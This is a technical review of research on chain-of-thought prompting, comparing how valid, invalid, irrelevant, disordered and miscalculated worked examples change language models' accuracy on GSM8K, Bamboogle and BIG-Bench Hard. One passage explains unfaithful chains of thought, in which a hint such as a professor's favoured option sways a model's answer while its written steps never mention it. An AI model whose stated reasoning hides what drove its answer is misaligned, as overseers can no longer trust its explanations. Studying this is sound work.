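# Wrong reasoning in prompts and unverbalised biases in chain-of-thought explanations

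## Prompts, worked examples and chains of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In its original form, the prompt contains a few solved problems, with their working, followed by the question. Experiments since 2022 suggest that the working often does not have to be correct for the technique to help.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem in which Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. How many are left? The sensible solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The researchers also wrote a solution that reaches 39 through steps that make no sense. It calculates that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 to the 35 eaten to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem.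 A model prompted with several solutions like this one solved new word problems far more often than when it was prompted with the same problems and only their answers.

A demonstration is a solved example in a prompt. It can affect the model's output but doesn't change its weights, the numbers set by training. In answer-only prompting, the demonstrations contain only questions and answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, added the working, called a rationale. In the paper's standard illustration, the demonstration asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The answer-only version gives just "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought (CoT) version first says that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had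 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It replied 27 after the answer-only demonstration, but after the CoT demonstration it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

The team used the same eight handwritten demonstrations for nearly all of its arithmetic tests, and on the hardest of these, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. The gain appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (weights). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when the demonstrations gave only answers. On problems that take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. The wording of the demonstrations mattered much less. When two other members of the team wrote their own rationales for the same eight problems, both sets still beat answer-only prompting by a wide margin.

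Chain-of-thought prompting does not require demonstrations. In zero-shot CoT, the prompt contains only the new question and a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) first let the model continue from that phrase, then fed its steps back with a second phrase to elicit the final answer. They compared the methods on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, using two sets of arithmetic word problems.

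| What the model received | GSM8K (% correct) | MultiArith (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Eight answer-only demonstrations | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with rationales | 48.7 | 93.0 |

The third row deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of wrong demonstrations. Going from bare answers to full rationales added 33.1 points on GSM8K. The phrase alone, with no worked example of any kind, scored 25.1 points above the bare answers, about three quarters of that gain, and the share on MultiArith is the same. So on this model most of the benefit was there for any prompt that got it to write steps. A nonsensical rationale that beats bare answers has cleared a fairly low bar. (Kojima and colleagues ran each set of demonstrations only once, so small differences in the table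 mean little.)

Reasoning models need neither the phrase nor the examples, because their developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before every answer. A prompt can pass some of that habit to ordinary models. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used long solutions from three open reasoning models as demonstrations for models without such training. With solutions from one of these, QwQ-32B, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 31.0% to 42.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and its average output more than doubled in length. But with demonstrations from the same source, a smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.0% on GSM8K.

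### The rationale in the prompt and the chain the model writes

Papers often use "chain of thought" both for the reasoning that a person puts in the prompt and for the reasoning that the model produces. This report uses "rationale" for the first and "chain of thought" (CoT) only for the second, because confusing them makes two separate puzzles look like one.

Yang and colleagues write the process as a product of two probabilities:

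P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

X is the set of N demonstrations, each a triple (qᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ) of a question, its rationale and its answer. The new question is q, the chain of thought that the model writes is r, and the model's answer is a. The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes these steps after reading the demonstrations and the question. The second is the probability that it then gives this answer, after also reading its own steps. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any system that writes steps and then an answer, whatever happens inside that system.

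In the example about Leah's chocolates, the problem is q₁, the nonsense about 10, 45 and 6 is r₁, and 39 is a₁. All three are part of X. The cafeteria problem could be q. When a researcher spoils the rationale, only X changes. Both factors in the equation are conditioned on X, so the change could make the model write worse steps, make it worse at getting from the steps to the answer, or have almost no effect. The equation doesn't require r to resemble r₁, so a model can read nonsense about chocolates and then write sound arithmetic about apples.

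An unfaithful chain of thought is a different fault, which concerns how r relates to a. It can occur when every demonstration is flawless or when there are none. In the simplest case, the second factor barely depends on r, and the model would have given the same answer whatever steps it had written. In another case, the question includes a remark that a professor favours option B, and the remark causes the model to answer B, but the steps never mention it. The remark may also influence the steps themselves, leading the model to write ones that argue for B. The answer then does follow from the steps, but they still omit the remark's influence. Faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, is therefore separate from correctness.

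In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached the right answer on GSM8K. All but two were logically and mathematically correct. This is good evidence that sound steps and right answers go together, but reading the chains cannot establish whether the answers came from the steps, since a model that reached the answer by some other route could also write a correct derivation of it.

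### The tests

Six sets of questions recur in this literature:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, with 1,319 questions in its test portion.
- MATH draws on high-school mathematics competitions and is much harder; MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of its problems.
- Bamboogle has 125 factual questions that require the model to combine facts, in the manner of "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?"
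- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 varied tasks, many of them logical or symbolic, on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, among them law, medicine and history.
- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer.

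### Wrong labels and misleading instructions

The Leah result had a precedent in simpler tasks. In a classification task, a model sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, and a demonstration pairs a text with its label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 such pairs, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The 12 models reported are six language models, each used with two ways of scoring answers. The largest, the original GPT-3, was tested on only six of the datasets.

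Since the labels could be random, Min and colleagues tested what else the demonstrations contributed. Replacing the real texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Dropping the format that pairs each text with a label removed nearly all of the benefit. The team concluded that demonstrations mostly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format a reply, and that the model learned which label fits which text in earlier training.

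Instructions seemed just as dispensable. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested different instructions for language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some instructions described that task, some described a different one, and some were unrelated text about fish stock. One model, T0++, scored 78% both when asked whether the first sentence justified the second and when asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%.

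In 8 of the 11 combinations of model and number of examples, proper instructions did significantly better than at least one type of misleading instruction, so the usual summary that misleading instructions do little harm is too strong. Irrelevant text did less harm, and proper instructions significantly beat it in only two combinations. GPT-3 showed no significant difference between proper instructions and either misleading or irrelevant ones. Most of the runs with examples also trained the model's weights on those examples, whereas putting a demonstration in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

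On arithmetic, by contrast, a few words of instruction can determine whether a model succeeds when the task needs written steps. Kojima and colleagues reported a score of 17.7% on MultiArith with no added phrase, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." Adding "but reach an incorrect answer" to a phrase that asked for steps gave 18.7%. That score doesn't show that the model was confused, because a model that followed the instruction would also score badly.

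In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) challenged the finding about labels soon after it appeared, objecting that an average over many datasets hides the ones where correct labels matter. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and used its slope to measure sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. The slope was 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset and slightly negative for a few others. The tasks with the flattest slopes were mostly ones the models could hardly do anyway. This is a serious objection to the original claim, because wrong labels cannot remove a benefit that a model never got from correct ones. Min and colleagues themselves reported a loss of nearly 14 points in their worst case.

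The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model's size. Reversing every label, unlike randomising them, gives a model a consistent rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), written mostly by Google researchers, reversed the labels in the prompt but still marked answers against the true ones. Small models' accuracy stayed almost the same. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had largely adopted the reversed rule. No version of the original GPT-3 fell below guessing. The largest model in the random-label study was one of those versions, which helps to reconcile the two sets of results. Instruction tuning reduced the effect. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version stayed at or above guessing.

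Where the threshold lies is less clear. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched reversed labels on film reviews about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. But Yang and colleagues got an 8-billion-parameter model to follow reversed answers. The model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, and each demonstration gave a correct rationale followed by the wrong yes-or-no answer. Four or five such demonstrations hardly changed its accuracy, but as the number grew towards 40, the model increasingly gave the reversed answer.

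## Kinds of wrong reasoning, and how much of the gain survives each

The sums in the nonsense solution about Leah's chocolates are all correct, but together they have nothing to do with how many chocolates are left. Wang and colleagues spoiled eight arithmetic demonstrations in this way, and all 19 equations in them are correct. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, spoiled the same problem in the opposite way. They kept the right operations in the right order but wrote that 32 + 42 = 62. On text-davinci-002, the first kind of error kept most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, while the second led to a lower score than bare answers did.

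### Five ways to spoil a rationale

The table applies five kinds of error to the Leah problem, whose answer is 39. The first four rows paraphrase rationales from the experiments, and the last is an illustration.

| Kind of error | Rationale | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| False calculation | They had 32 + 42 = 62 at first and 62 − 35 = 27 after eating. The answer is 27. | The facts from the question, the choice of operations and their order |
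| Invalid steps | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. The answer is 39. | The facts from the question, the topic, each sum and the answer |
| Irrelevant content | Patricia will cut off 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31, so she needs 50. She has 29 and must grow 21 more. The answer is 21. | The arithmetic and the logic, but for a different question |
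| Disordered steps | They ate 32 + 42 = 74 and had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35, which makes 42. The answer is 39. | The topic, both equations and the answer |
| Wrong final answer | They had 32 + 42 = 74 at first and 74 − 35 = 39 after eating. The answer is 27. | Everything except the answer |

These kinds of wrong reasoning overlap. Carrying a false sum through to the end produces a wrong answer, and so does answering a question about chocolates with a correct calculation about Patricia's hair. The invalid rationales from Wang and colleagues mostly end in the right answer, but some don't. One of the eight arithmetic rationales leaves Michael with 37 golf balls instead of 33. One of the four factual rationales has the wrong man living longer, and another wrongly gives intoxication as the cause of death of Gianni Versace, who was shot. So it isn't always possible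 to blame a drop in accuracy on a single fault.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have long since replaced them all. The scores below may not hold for later models.

### The share of the gain that survives

Wang and colleagues drew 800 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and used all 125 in Bamboogle. Their main model was text-davinci-002. They started from published demonstrations, eight for arithmetic and four for factual questions. They lightly edited these and rewrote every rationale by hand, keeping the opening steps, which restate facts from the question, and replacing every step that derived something.

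In the factual example, the task is to find Dambar Shah's grandchild. The valid rationale goes from Dambar Shah to his son Krishna Shah, and then to Krishna's child, Rudra Shah. The invalid one starts from Dambar Shah's kingdom, goes to the prince who founded it, and then names Rudra Shah as that prince's child. Its answer is right, but its steps don't show that Rudra Shah is Dambar Shah's grandchild.

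On GSM8K, the model answered 15.4% of the questions correctly with answer-only demonstrations, 48.5% with valid rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. The paper's headline claim is that invalid rationales achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones, and 39.5 / 48.5 is 81%. But this ratio includes questions that the model could answer without any rationale. By the same measure, answer-only demonstrations achieve 15.4 / 48.5, or 32%, of the performance of valid rationales.

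A fairer measure subtracts the answer-only score first. The retained gain is the share of the improvement that remains when the rationales are wrong:

retained gain = (wrong − answer-only) / (valid − answer-only)

For GSM8K this gives (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1, or 73%. A retained gain of 100% means that the errors did not reduce performance, 0% means that the flawed rationales gave no improvement over having none, and a negative value means that they made performance worse than having none. The measure is erratic when valid rationales add little, because the denominator is then small.

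Results on Bamboogle were similar. Wang and colleagues scored it by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Answer-only prompting scored 20.6, valid rationales 45.2 and invalid rationales 39.4. The invalid rationales therefore reached 87% of the valid rationales' score and kept 76% of their gain over answer-only prompting.

The 90% figure comes from a different score. Wang and colleagues also checked the model's own chains of thought for the intermediate results that a correct solution needs, such as the 74 in the Leah problem. On GSM8K, the chains contained 43.9% of these results when the rationales in the prompt were valid and 39.8% when they were invalid, which is 91% as many. This ratio can't be converted into a retained gain, because a model that gives only an answer writes no steps to score.

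### Testing whether the loss is systematic

Wang and colleagues concluded that there was "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the valid and invalid prompts, partly because the invalid prompt sometimes did better. The model answered 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions correctly with one prompt but not the other. It answered 62 of these correctly only with the invalid prompt.

That leaves 134 questions on which it was right only with the valid prompt. Any change in a prompt will make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so it is no surprise that 62 questions went the other way. The important question is whether chance could easily produce a split of 134 to 62.

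McNemar's test is the standard way to find out when two methods face the same questions. It sets aside the 604 questions on which the prompts led to the same result, since those cannot favour either prompt. If the two were equally good, each of the other 196 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The expected split would be 98 to 98, with a standard deviation of √196 / 2 = 7. The observed 134 is 36 above 98, which is just over five standard deviations. The usual form of the test squares that distance:

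(134 − 62)² / (134 + 62) = 72² / 196 ≈ 26

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 26 less than once in a million. The loss on GSM8K is therefore systematic, contrary to what Wang and colleagues concluded. The loss is 72 questions out of 800, or 9 percentage points, which matches the gap between 48.5% and 39.5%. A rough 95% interval for that gap is 5.6 to 12.4 points. If the total gain is treated as exact, between about 63% and 83% of it is retained.

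The test compares only these two prompts, because Wang and colleagues wrote one set of invalid rationales for each task. A different set might preserve more or less of the gain.

On Bamboogle the prompts led to different results on 20 questions, with the valid prompt doing better on 14 and the invalid one on 6. The test statistic is 8² / 20 = 3.2, below the threshold. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. There may be a loss of the same size as on GSM8K, but 125 questions are too few to establish it.

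The rest of the evidence for equivalence comes from what the model wrote. When it reached a right answer after reading invalid rationales, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues also read 20 chains that failed only with the invalid prompt and 20 that failed only with the valid one. Calculation errors made up 20% of the failures in both groups. Missing steps made up 35% of the failures with the invalid prompt and 25% with the valid one, while misunderstandings of the question made up 45% and 55%, respectively. The gap between the prompts was also about the same for short and long problems.

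These findings fit well with a systematic loss. They suggest that the invalid rationales made the model's ordinary mistakes more frequent rather than leading it to write nonsense.

### Irrelevant and disordered rationales

Two other kinds of error, irrelevance and incoherence, reduce the gain far more. Wang and colleagues noticed that their invalid rationales were still relevant, because they used the numbers, people and relations of their own question, and still coherent, because later steps built on earlier ones. The team then took the valid rationales and removed either relevance, by substituting material from elsewhere, or coherence, by shuffling the parts. They repeated the experiments on text-davinci-003, a newer version of the main model, on Google's PaLM, and on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions.

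| GSM8K accuracy (%) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Disordered steps | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant content | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

On text-davinci-002, disordered rationales kept 23% of the gain, and irrelevant ones did worse than no rationales. The pattern was similar on text-davinci-003 and PaLM, where invalid steps kept 92% and 76% of the gain, respectively, and irrelevant content kept almost none.

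The score of 11.0% reflects two faults in the irrelevant demonstrations. The question is about Leah's chocolates, but the rationale is about Patricia's hair and uses different numbers, so it ends in 21 instead of 39. Wang and colleagues also tested each fault separately. When the rationale was about Patricia but used Leah's numbers and ended in 39, accuracy was 32.8%, which preserved 53% of the gain. When it was about Leah but used the wrong numbers and ended in 21, accuracy was 27.5%, which preserved 37%. Only the combination was worse than bare answers. Because changing the numbers also changed the answer, the experiment does not show how much of the damage each caused.

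Shuffling the sentences around the numbers and equations in a rationale left accuracy at 25.8%, lower than the 35.8% after shuffling only the numbers and equations.

Unlike invalid steps, these faults often spread to the model's own chain of thought. In a sample of 20 chains written after wholly irrelevant demonstrations, 15 were themselves irrelevant to the question. Many drifted to stock topics of word problems, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. After demonstrations with shuffled sentences, 14 chains out of 20 were incoherent. These demonstrations damaged the steps that the model writes, which are the first factor in the previous section's product of two probabilities. This is enough to explain the low scores, since irrelevant or incoherent steps are unlikely to lead to the right answer.

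Other teams also found that relevance matters, though they differ on how much. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, used a smaller version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. They kept the numbers in each rationale but changed the people and objects, so that a question about Shawn's toys came with a rationale about Teddy's cookies. GSM8K accuracy fell from 27.4% to 16.6%. Answer-only prompting scored 10.1%, so the mismatched rationales kept 38% of the gain. The model often copied the mismatch, for example by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples.

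Ye and colleagues paired each demonstration's question with a rationale from another demonstration. Three older models then scored between 1% and 3% on GSM8K, well below their answer-only scores. With the same change, however, text-davinci-002 scored 34.5%, above its answer-only score of 26.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the 11.0% that Wang and colleagues found on the same model, and shows how much scores depend on the details of a prompt.

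Flan-PaLM is the exception throughout. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of spoiled rationale, including some with scrambled or irrelevant steps, and on GSM8K all seven scored slightly higher than the valid rationales, between 63.9% and 65.8%. They attribute this to Flan-PaLM's training, which included arithmetic and factual questions with written solutions. On Bamboogle, the model scored 56.9 with valid rationales and between 49.3 and 54.0 with spoiled ones, compared with 36.5 for answer-only prompting.

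### Harder and more varied tasks

Critics objected that findings like these came from a handful of fairly easy tasks. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts with valid reasoning, invalid reasoning and answers only on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. It tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, with three demonstrations and roughly 200 to 250 test questions per task. Averaged over the tasks, valid reasoning did best, invalid reasoning came close behind, and both beat answer-only prompting. The order varied a good deal from task to task.

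This widens the range of tasks considerably, but it supports "equivalent gains" less strongly than the title suggests. The researchers had the resources to test only one model, and they chose Codex because it had the highest scores on these tasks with CoT prompting in earlier published results. Those high scores came mostly from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical formulas. On ordinary language tasks, rationales improved Codex's results only modestly or even made them worse. An average over all 23 tasks therefore includes some on which there was little gain to lose, which was also the objection to averaging in the experiments on random labels. The paper compares the averages in graphs but does not report a test of the difference like the one above.

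The researchers wrote each invalid prompt once and did not adjust it afterwards. This guards against picking the wording that gave the most striking result, and they point out that tuning could have raised the scores further. But each task's result also depends on a single invalid prompt, and some of these prompts were only mildly illogical.

Their example from the task on Boolean expressions shows how mild. A Boolean expression is a formula made of True, False and words such as "not", each "not" turning True into False and the reverse. The question is to find the value of

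not ((not not True))

The expression reverses True three times, so the answer is False. The valid rationale is to work out the inner bracket, get True, and reverse it. In the invalid rationale, the researchers wrote that English does not permit multiple negatives, and so replaced "not not True" with "not True". This is an error, since "not not True" is True and "not True" is False. The whole expression then had two "not"s, and the researchers dropped one "by the same logic". This left "not True", which is False, the right answer.

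The two errors cancel, because removing a pair of "not"s never changes the value of an expression. The made-up rule gives wrong answers elsewhere, for example on "not not True" by itself. But much of the rationale is still correct. Like the valid one, it opens with the right order of operations, which is brackets, "not", "and", then "or". It simplifies the expression from the inside outwards, as it should, and ends with a true statement about the value of "not True" and the correct answer. A model could ignore the two false steps and still learn from the rest how to approach the task.

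The invalid demonstration for the date task is similar. Its reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018, and one year before today is 11/11/2018. The middle date is wrong and the last step does not follow from it, yet the last date is the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the reasoning in their prompts as "completely illogical", which is an exaggeration for these two examples. This matters because the finding is less surprising if the prompts are less flawed.

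The researchers made their invalid prompts by rewriting the valid ones that Suzgun and colleagues had published for these tasks in 2022, and found that at least three of the originals already contained errors. In one, −41 became −61 partway through a multiplication by −3, but the result was still given as 123, the correct answer for −41, instead of 183. Another placed a walker at (0, 7) who should have been back at (0, 0). The third error, as Schaeffer and colleagues quote it, is a misspelt name, "Vine" for "Vina", which is hardly a logical error. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed all three.

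The discovery is a useful warning that reasoning called "valid" in this literature has sometimes not been checked. It adds little evidence that models tolerate invalid reasoning, because an isolated error leaves most of a prompt intact.

### False calculations

Two studies from 2022 corrupted calculations and other facts inside the rationales, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh called the equations and fixed structures in a rationale its patterns. They wrote demonstrations with wrong patterns, such as 5 + 3 = 7 in arithmetic or the claim that two days after 2/2/2022 is 2/6/2022. They tested PaLM on GSM8K, questions about dates, sorting single-digit numbers, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and averaged each score over three orders of the demonstrations. When they replaced the numbers in GSM8K demonstrations with Greek letters or with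 decimals, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored between 25.7% and 28.2%, about the same as with ordinary numbers. As Wang and colleagues noted, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the questions to match, so these rationales were mostly still correct, and the results do not belong in discussions of wrong reasoning, where they often appear.

Ye and colleagues replaced the intermediate results in rationales with false values. They tested Meta's OPT-175B and three OpenAI models: davinci (the original GPT-3) and its successors text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The tasks were GSM8K, coin flips and letter concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of two words ("Bill Gates" gives "ls"). All the scores are multiples of half a point, which would be consistent with a sample of 200 questions per task.

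| Study, model and task | Answer-only (%) | Valid (%) | Corrupted (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, PaLM-62B, GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 83% |
| Same, dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 97% |
| Same, sorting | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 129% |
| Same, sport | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 | −111% |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, Codex, GSM8K | 20.8 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 100% |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 16.1 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 118% |
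| Ye and colleagues, OPT-175B, GSM8K | 5.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 48% |
| Ye and colleagues, davinci, GSM8K | 7.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 51% |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-001, GSM8K | 11.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | −7% |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 | −32% |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-001, coin flips | 68.0 | 100 | 52.0 | −50% |
| Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-001, letters | 10.5 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 77% |

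The sport task is the clearest case of harm in the first study. The model has to say whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A valid rationale is that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The corrupted demonstrations had the wrong sport, such as soccer instead of basketball. Accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly below random guessing and 25 points below answer-only prompting.

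A plausible reason for the difference is that one false statement removes more of the sport task than of a word problem. A word-problem solution with a wrong sum still shows which numbers to combine and how. The sport task has only two facts, and the answer depends entirely on whether they match. If a demonstration gets one of them wrong, its rationale no longer supports its answer, or even supports the opposite one.

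Coin flips are a somewhat similar case. In one corrupted rationale from Ye and colleagues, a coin that starts heads up becomes tails up because someone did not flip it. With such rationales in the prompt, text-davinci-001 scored 16 points lower than with demonstrations that gave only answers, and was close to guessing. The newer text-davinci-002 scored 100%, but it had scored 99% without any rationales, so they had almost no room to improve its score.

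The results for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K are harder to reconcile. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that wrong patterns did no damage. Their 5.5-point improvement means little, because the score with valid rationales had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across orderings, but they saw no sign of a large loss. Ye and colleagues found a loss of 41 points on the same model and the same set of questions, a difference too large to be due to chance even with only 200 questions.

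Wrong final answers may explain part of the loss in the second study, where the false values carried through to the end, so that the Leah demonstration concludes with 27. But they cannot explain all of it. In the letter task, the corrupted demonstrations also ended in wrong answers, such as "ye" for "Bill Gates", and text-davinci-002 still scored 99.5%. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving intermediate results blank in the GSM8K rationales while keeping the correct final answer. The two versions scored 29.5% and 27.5%, compared with 26.5% for answer-only prompting. So in their set-up, the model lost nearly all of the gain even when the rationale contained no false statement and ended correctly.

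Neither team varied the final answer independently of the sums, so the conflict remains unresolved. It still rules out Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's general claim that the correctness of patterns is "practically immaterial", and their own result on sport also counts against that claim. It is equally hard to maintain that false calculations always hurt, because Codex scored the same with and without them. For this kind of error, the share of the gain retained on grade-school arithmetic ranged from below zero to above 100% within a single year, on a single model.

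## Whether newer models still benefit

Every retained gain in the previous section is a share of the improvement over answer-only prompting. That baseline suited text-davinci-002, which solved few word problems unless the prompt got it to write steps. Newer models often write steps unprompted, and reasoning models always do, so whether they still benefit from demonstrations, right or wrong, depends on what the demonstrations are compared with.

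### The choice of baseline

On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with invalid rationales, about the same as the 40.7% that Kojima and colleagues got with "Let's think step by step" alone. The figures come from separate experiments, so a gap of about one point isn't meaningful. But they suggest that even in 2022, invalid rationales had no advantage over simply asking for steps.

Valid rationales still scored about 8 points higher than the request alone. If a newer model reasons just as well after the request alone, valid rationales add nothing, and there is no gain for invalid ones to keep. Researchers can still measure whether wrong demonstrations do harm.

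Answer-only prompting can also exaggerate the benefit of rationales, because demonstrations without steps encourage the model to reply without steps. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that year, on 500 GSM8K problems. It scored 27.4% with four answer-only demonstrations and 69.2% with four rationales. If the model would have written steps anyway, part of that gap exists because the answer-only demonstrations lowered its score. On three of the study's other datasets, the model scored 2 to 5 points higher with answer-only demonstrations than with rationales.

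### Recent models on arithmetic

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts containing demonstrations with a zero-shot CoT baseline that gives the same instruction alone. The researchers tested a range of recent open models on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. The models included Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. All were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

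A scoring error made the demonstrations appear to help on GSM8K at first. Widely used evaluation tools took the last number in a model's output as its answer. The demonstrations ended in a phrase like "So the answer is 39", and models given them ended their outputs the same way. Without demonstrations, models put the answer in a box as instructed, and the tools could miss it. If a model boxed 39 and then mentioned that the sisters had eaten 35 chocolates, these tools would take 35 as its answer.

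Once the script read the boxed number, zero-shot CoT did better than every prompt with demonstrations. This first comparison was uneven because the team corrected only the zero-shot scores. In later experiments they corrected all the scores and got much the same result.

Before the correction, Cheng and colleagues also masked parts of the demonstrations. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the questions and the steps, and finally everything, including the closing phrase. Accuracy fell at each stage. It was still above the uncorrected zero-shot score when only the closing phrase was left, and fell to that score when everything was masked. Since the models could solve the problems without demonstrations, the masking had mostly removed information about how to present an answer.

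Comparing prompts with and without demonstrations can mislead, because the demonstrations may improve only the format. Kojima and colleagues partly guarded against this problem in 2022 by using a second phrase to elicit the final answer.

The remaining experiments tested whether demonstrations could improve the reasoning itself. The team chose eight solved problems from the training data by several methods, such as picking the most complex solutions or the most varied ones. In most cases the result was no better than zero-shot CoT, and often it was worse. Changing the number of demonstrations occasionally gave an advantage of about 0.2 points on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly every set of demonstrations lowered accuracy.

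Demonstrations written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the traditional ones. Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better on MATH with six demonstrations from Qwen2.5-Max than with none, but this was an exception.

This result is compatible with the finding that long solutions from reasoning models made good demonstrations. Yang and colleagues compared those solutions with short handwritten ones, not with having no demonstrations, and one kind of demonstration can work better than another even if neither improves on having none. For example, using solutions from QwQ-32B instead of handwritten ones raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH-500 from 59.0% to 63.8%.

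Demonstrations still considerably improved the accuracy of Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and of the newer but very small Llama 3.2 1B. Since the scoring was now correct, better formatting can't explain the improvement. But Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best without demonstrations, although both are much smaller than the two older models, so size alone doesn't determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing. The explanation for why spoiled rationales made little difference to Flan-PaLM was similar.

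They also conclude that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations, which goes too far given their own error analysis. When Llama 3.1 8B received eight demonstrations on GSM8K, its total number of errors changed by only one. Yet it got 92 questions wrong only without the demonstrations and 91 wrong only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed the result on 183 questions, but about equally in each direction, so there was almost no net benefit.

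The other evidence for the claim is maps of attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes the next. For a test question from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B gave little weight to the demonstrations. But low weights on several hundred words can add up, and the maps don't show how the model would have answered without the demonstrations.

### Noise is not wrong reasoning

The same study gave Qwen2.5 models demonstrations that were partly or wholly meaningless. One version replaced half of the text with "XXX", another put the words in random order, and a third replaced all of the text with "XXX". Accuracy hardly fell in most settings. The largest model did as well with half of the text replaced as with the original text, or slightly better.

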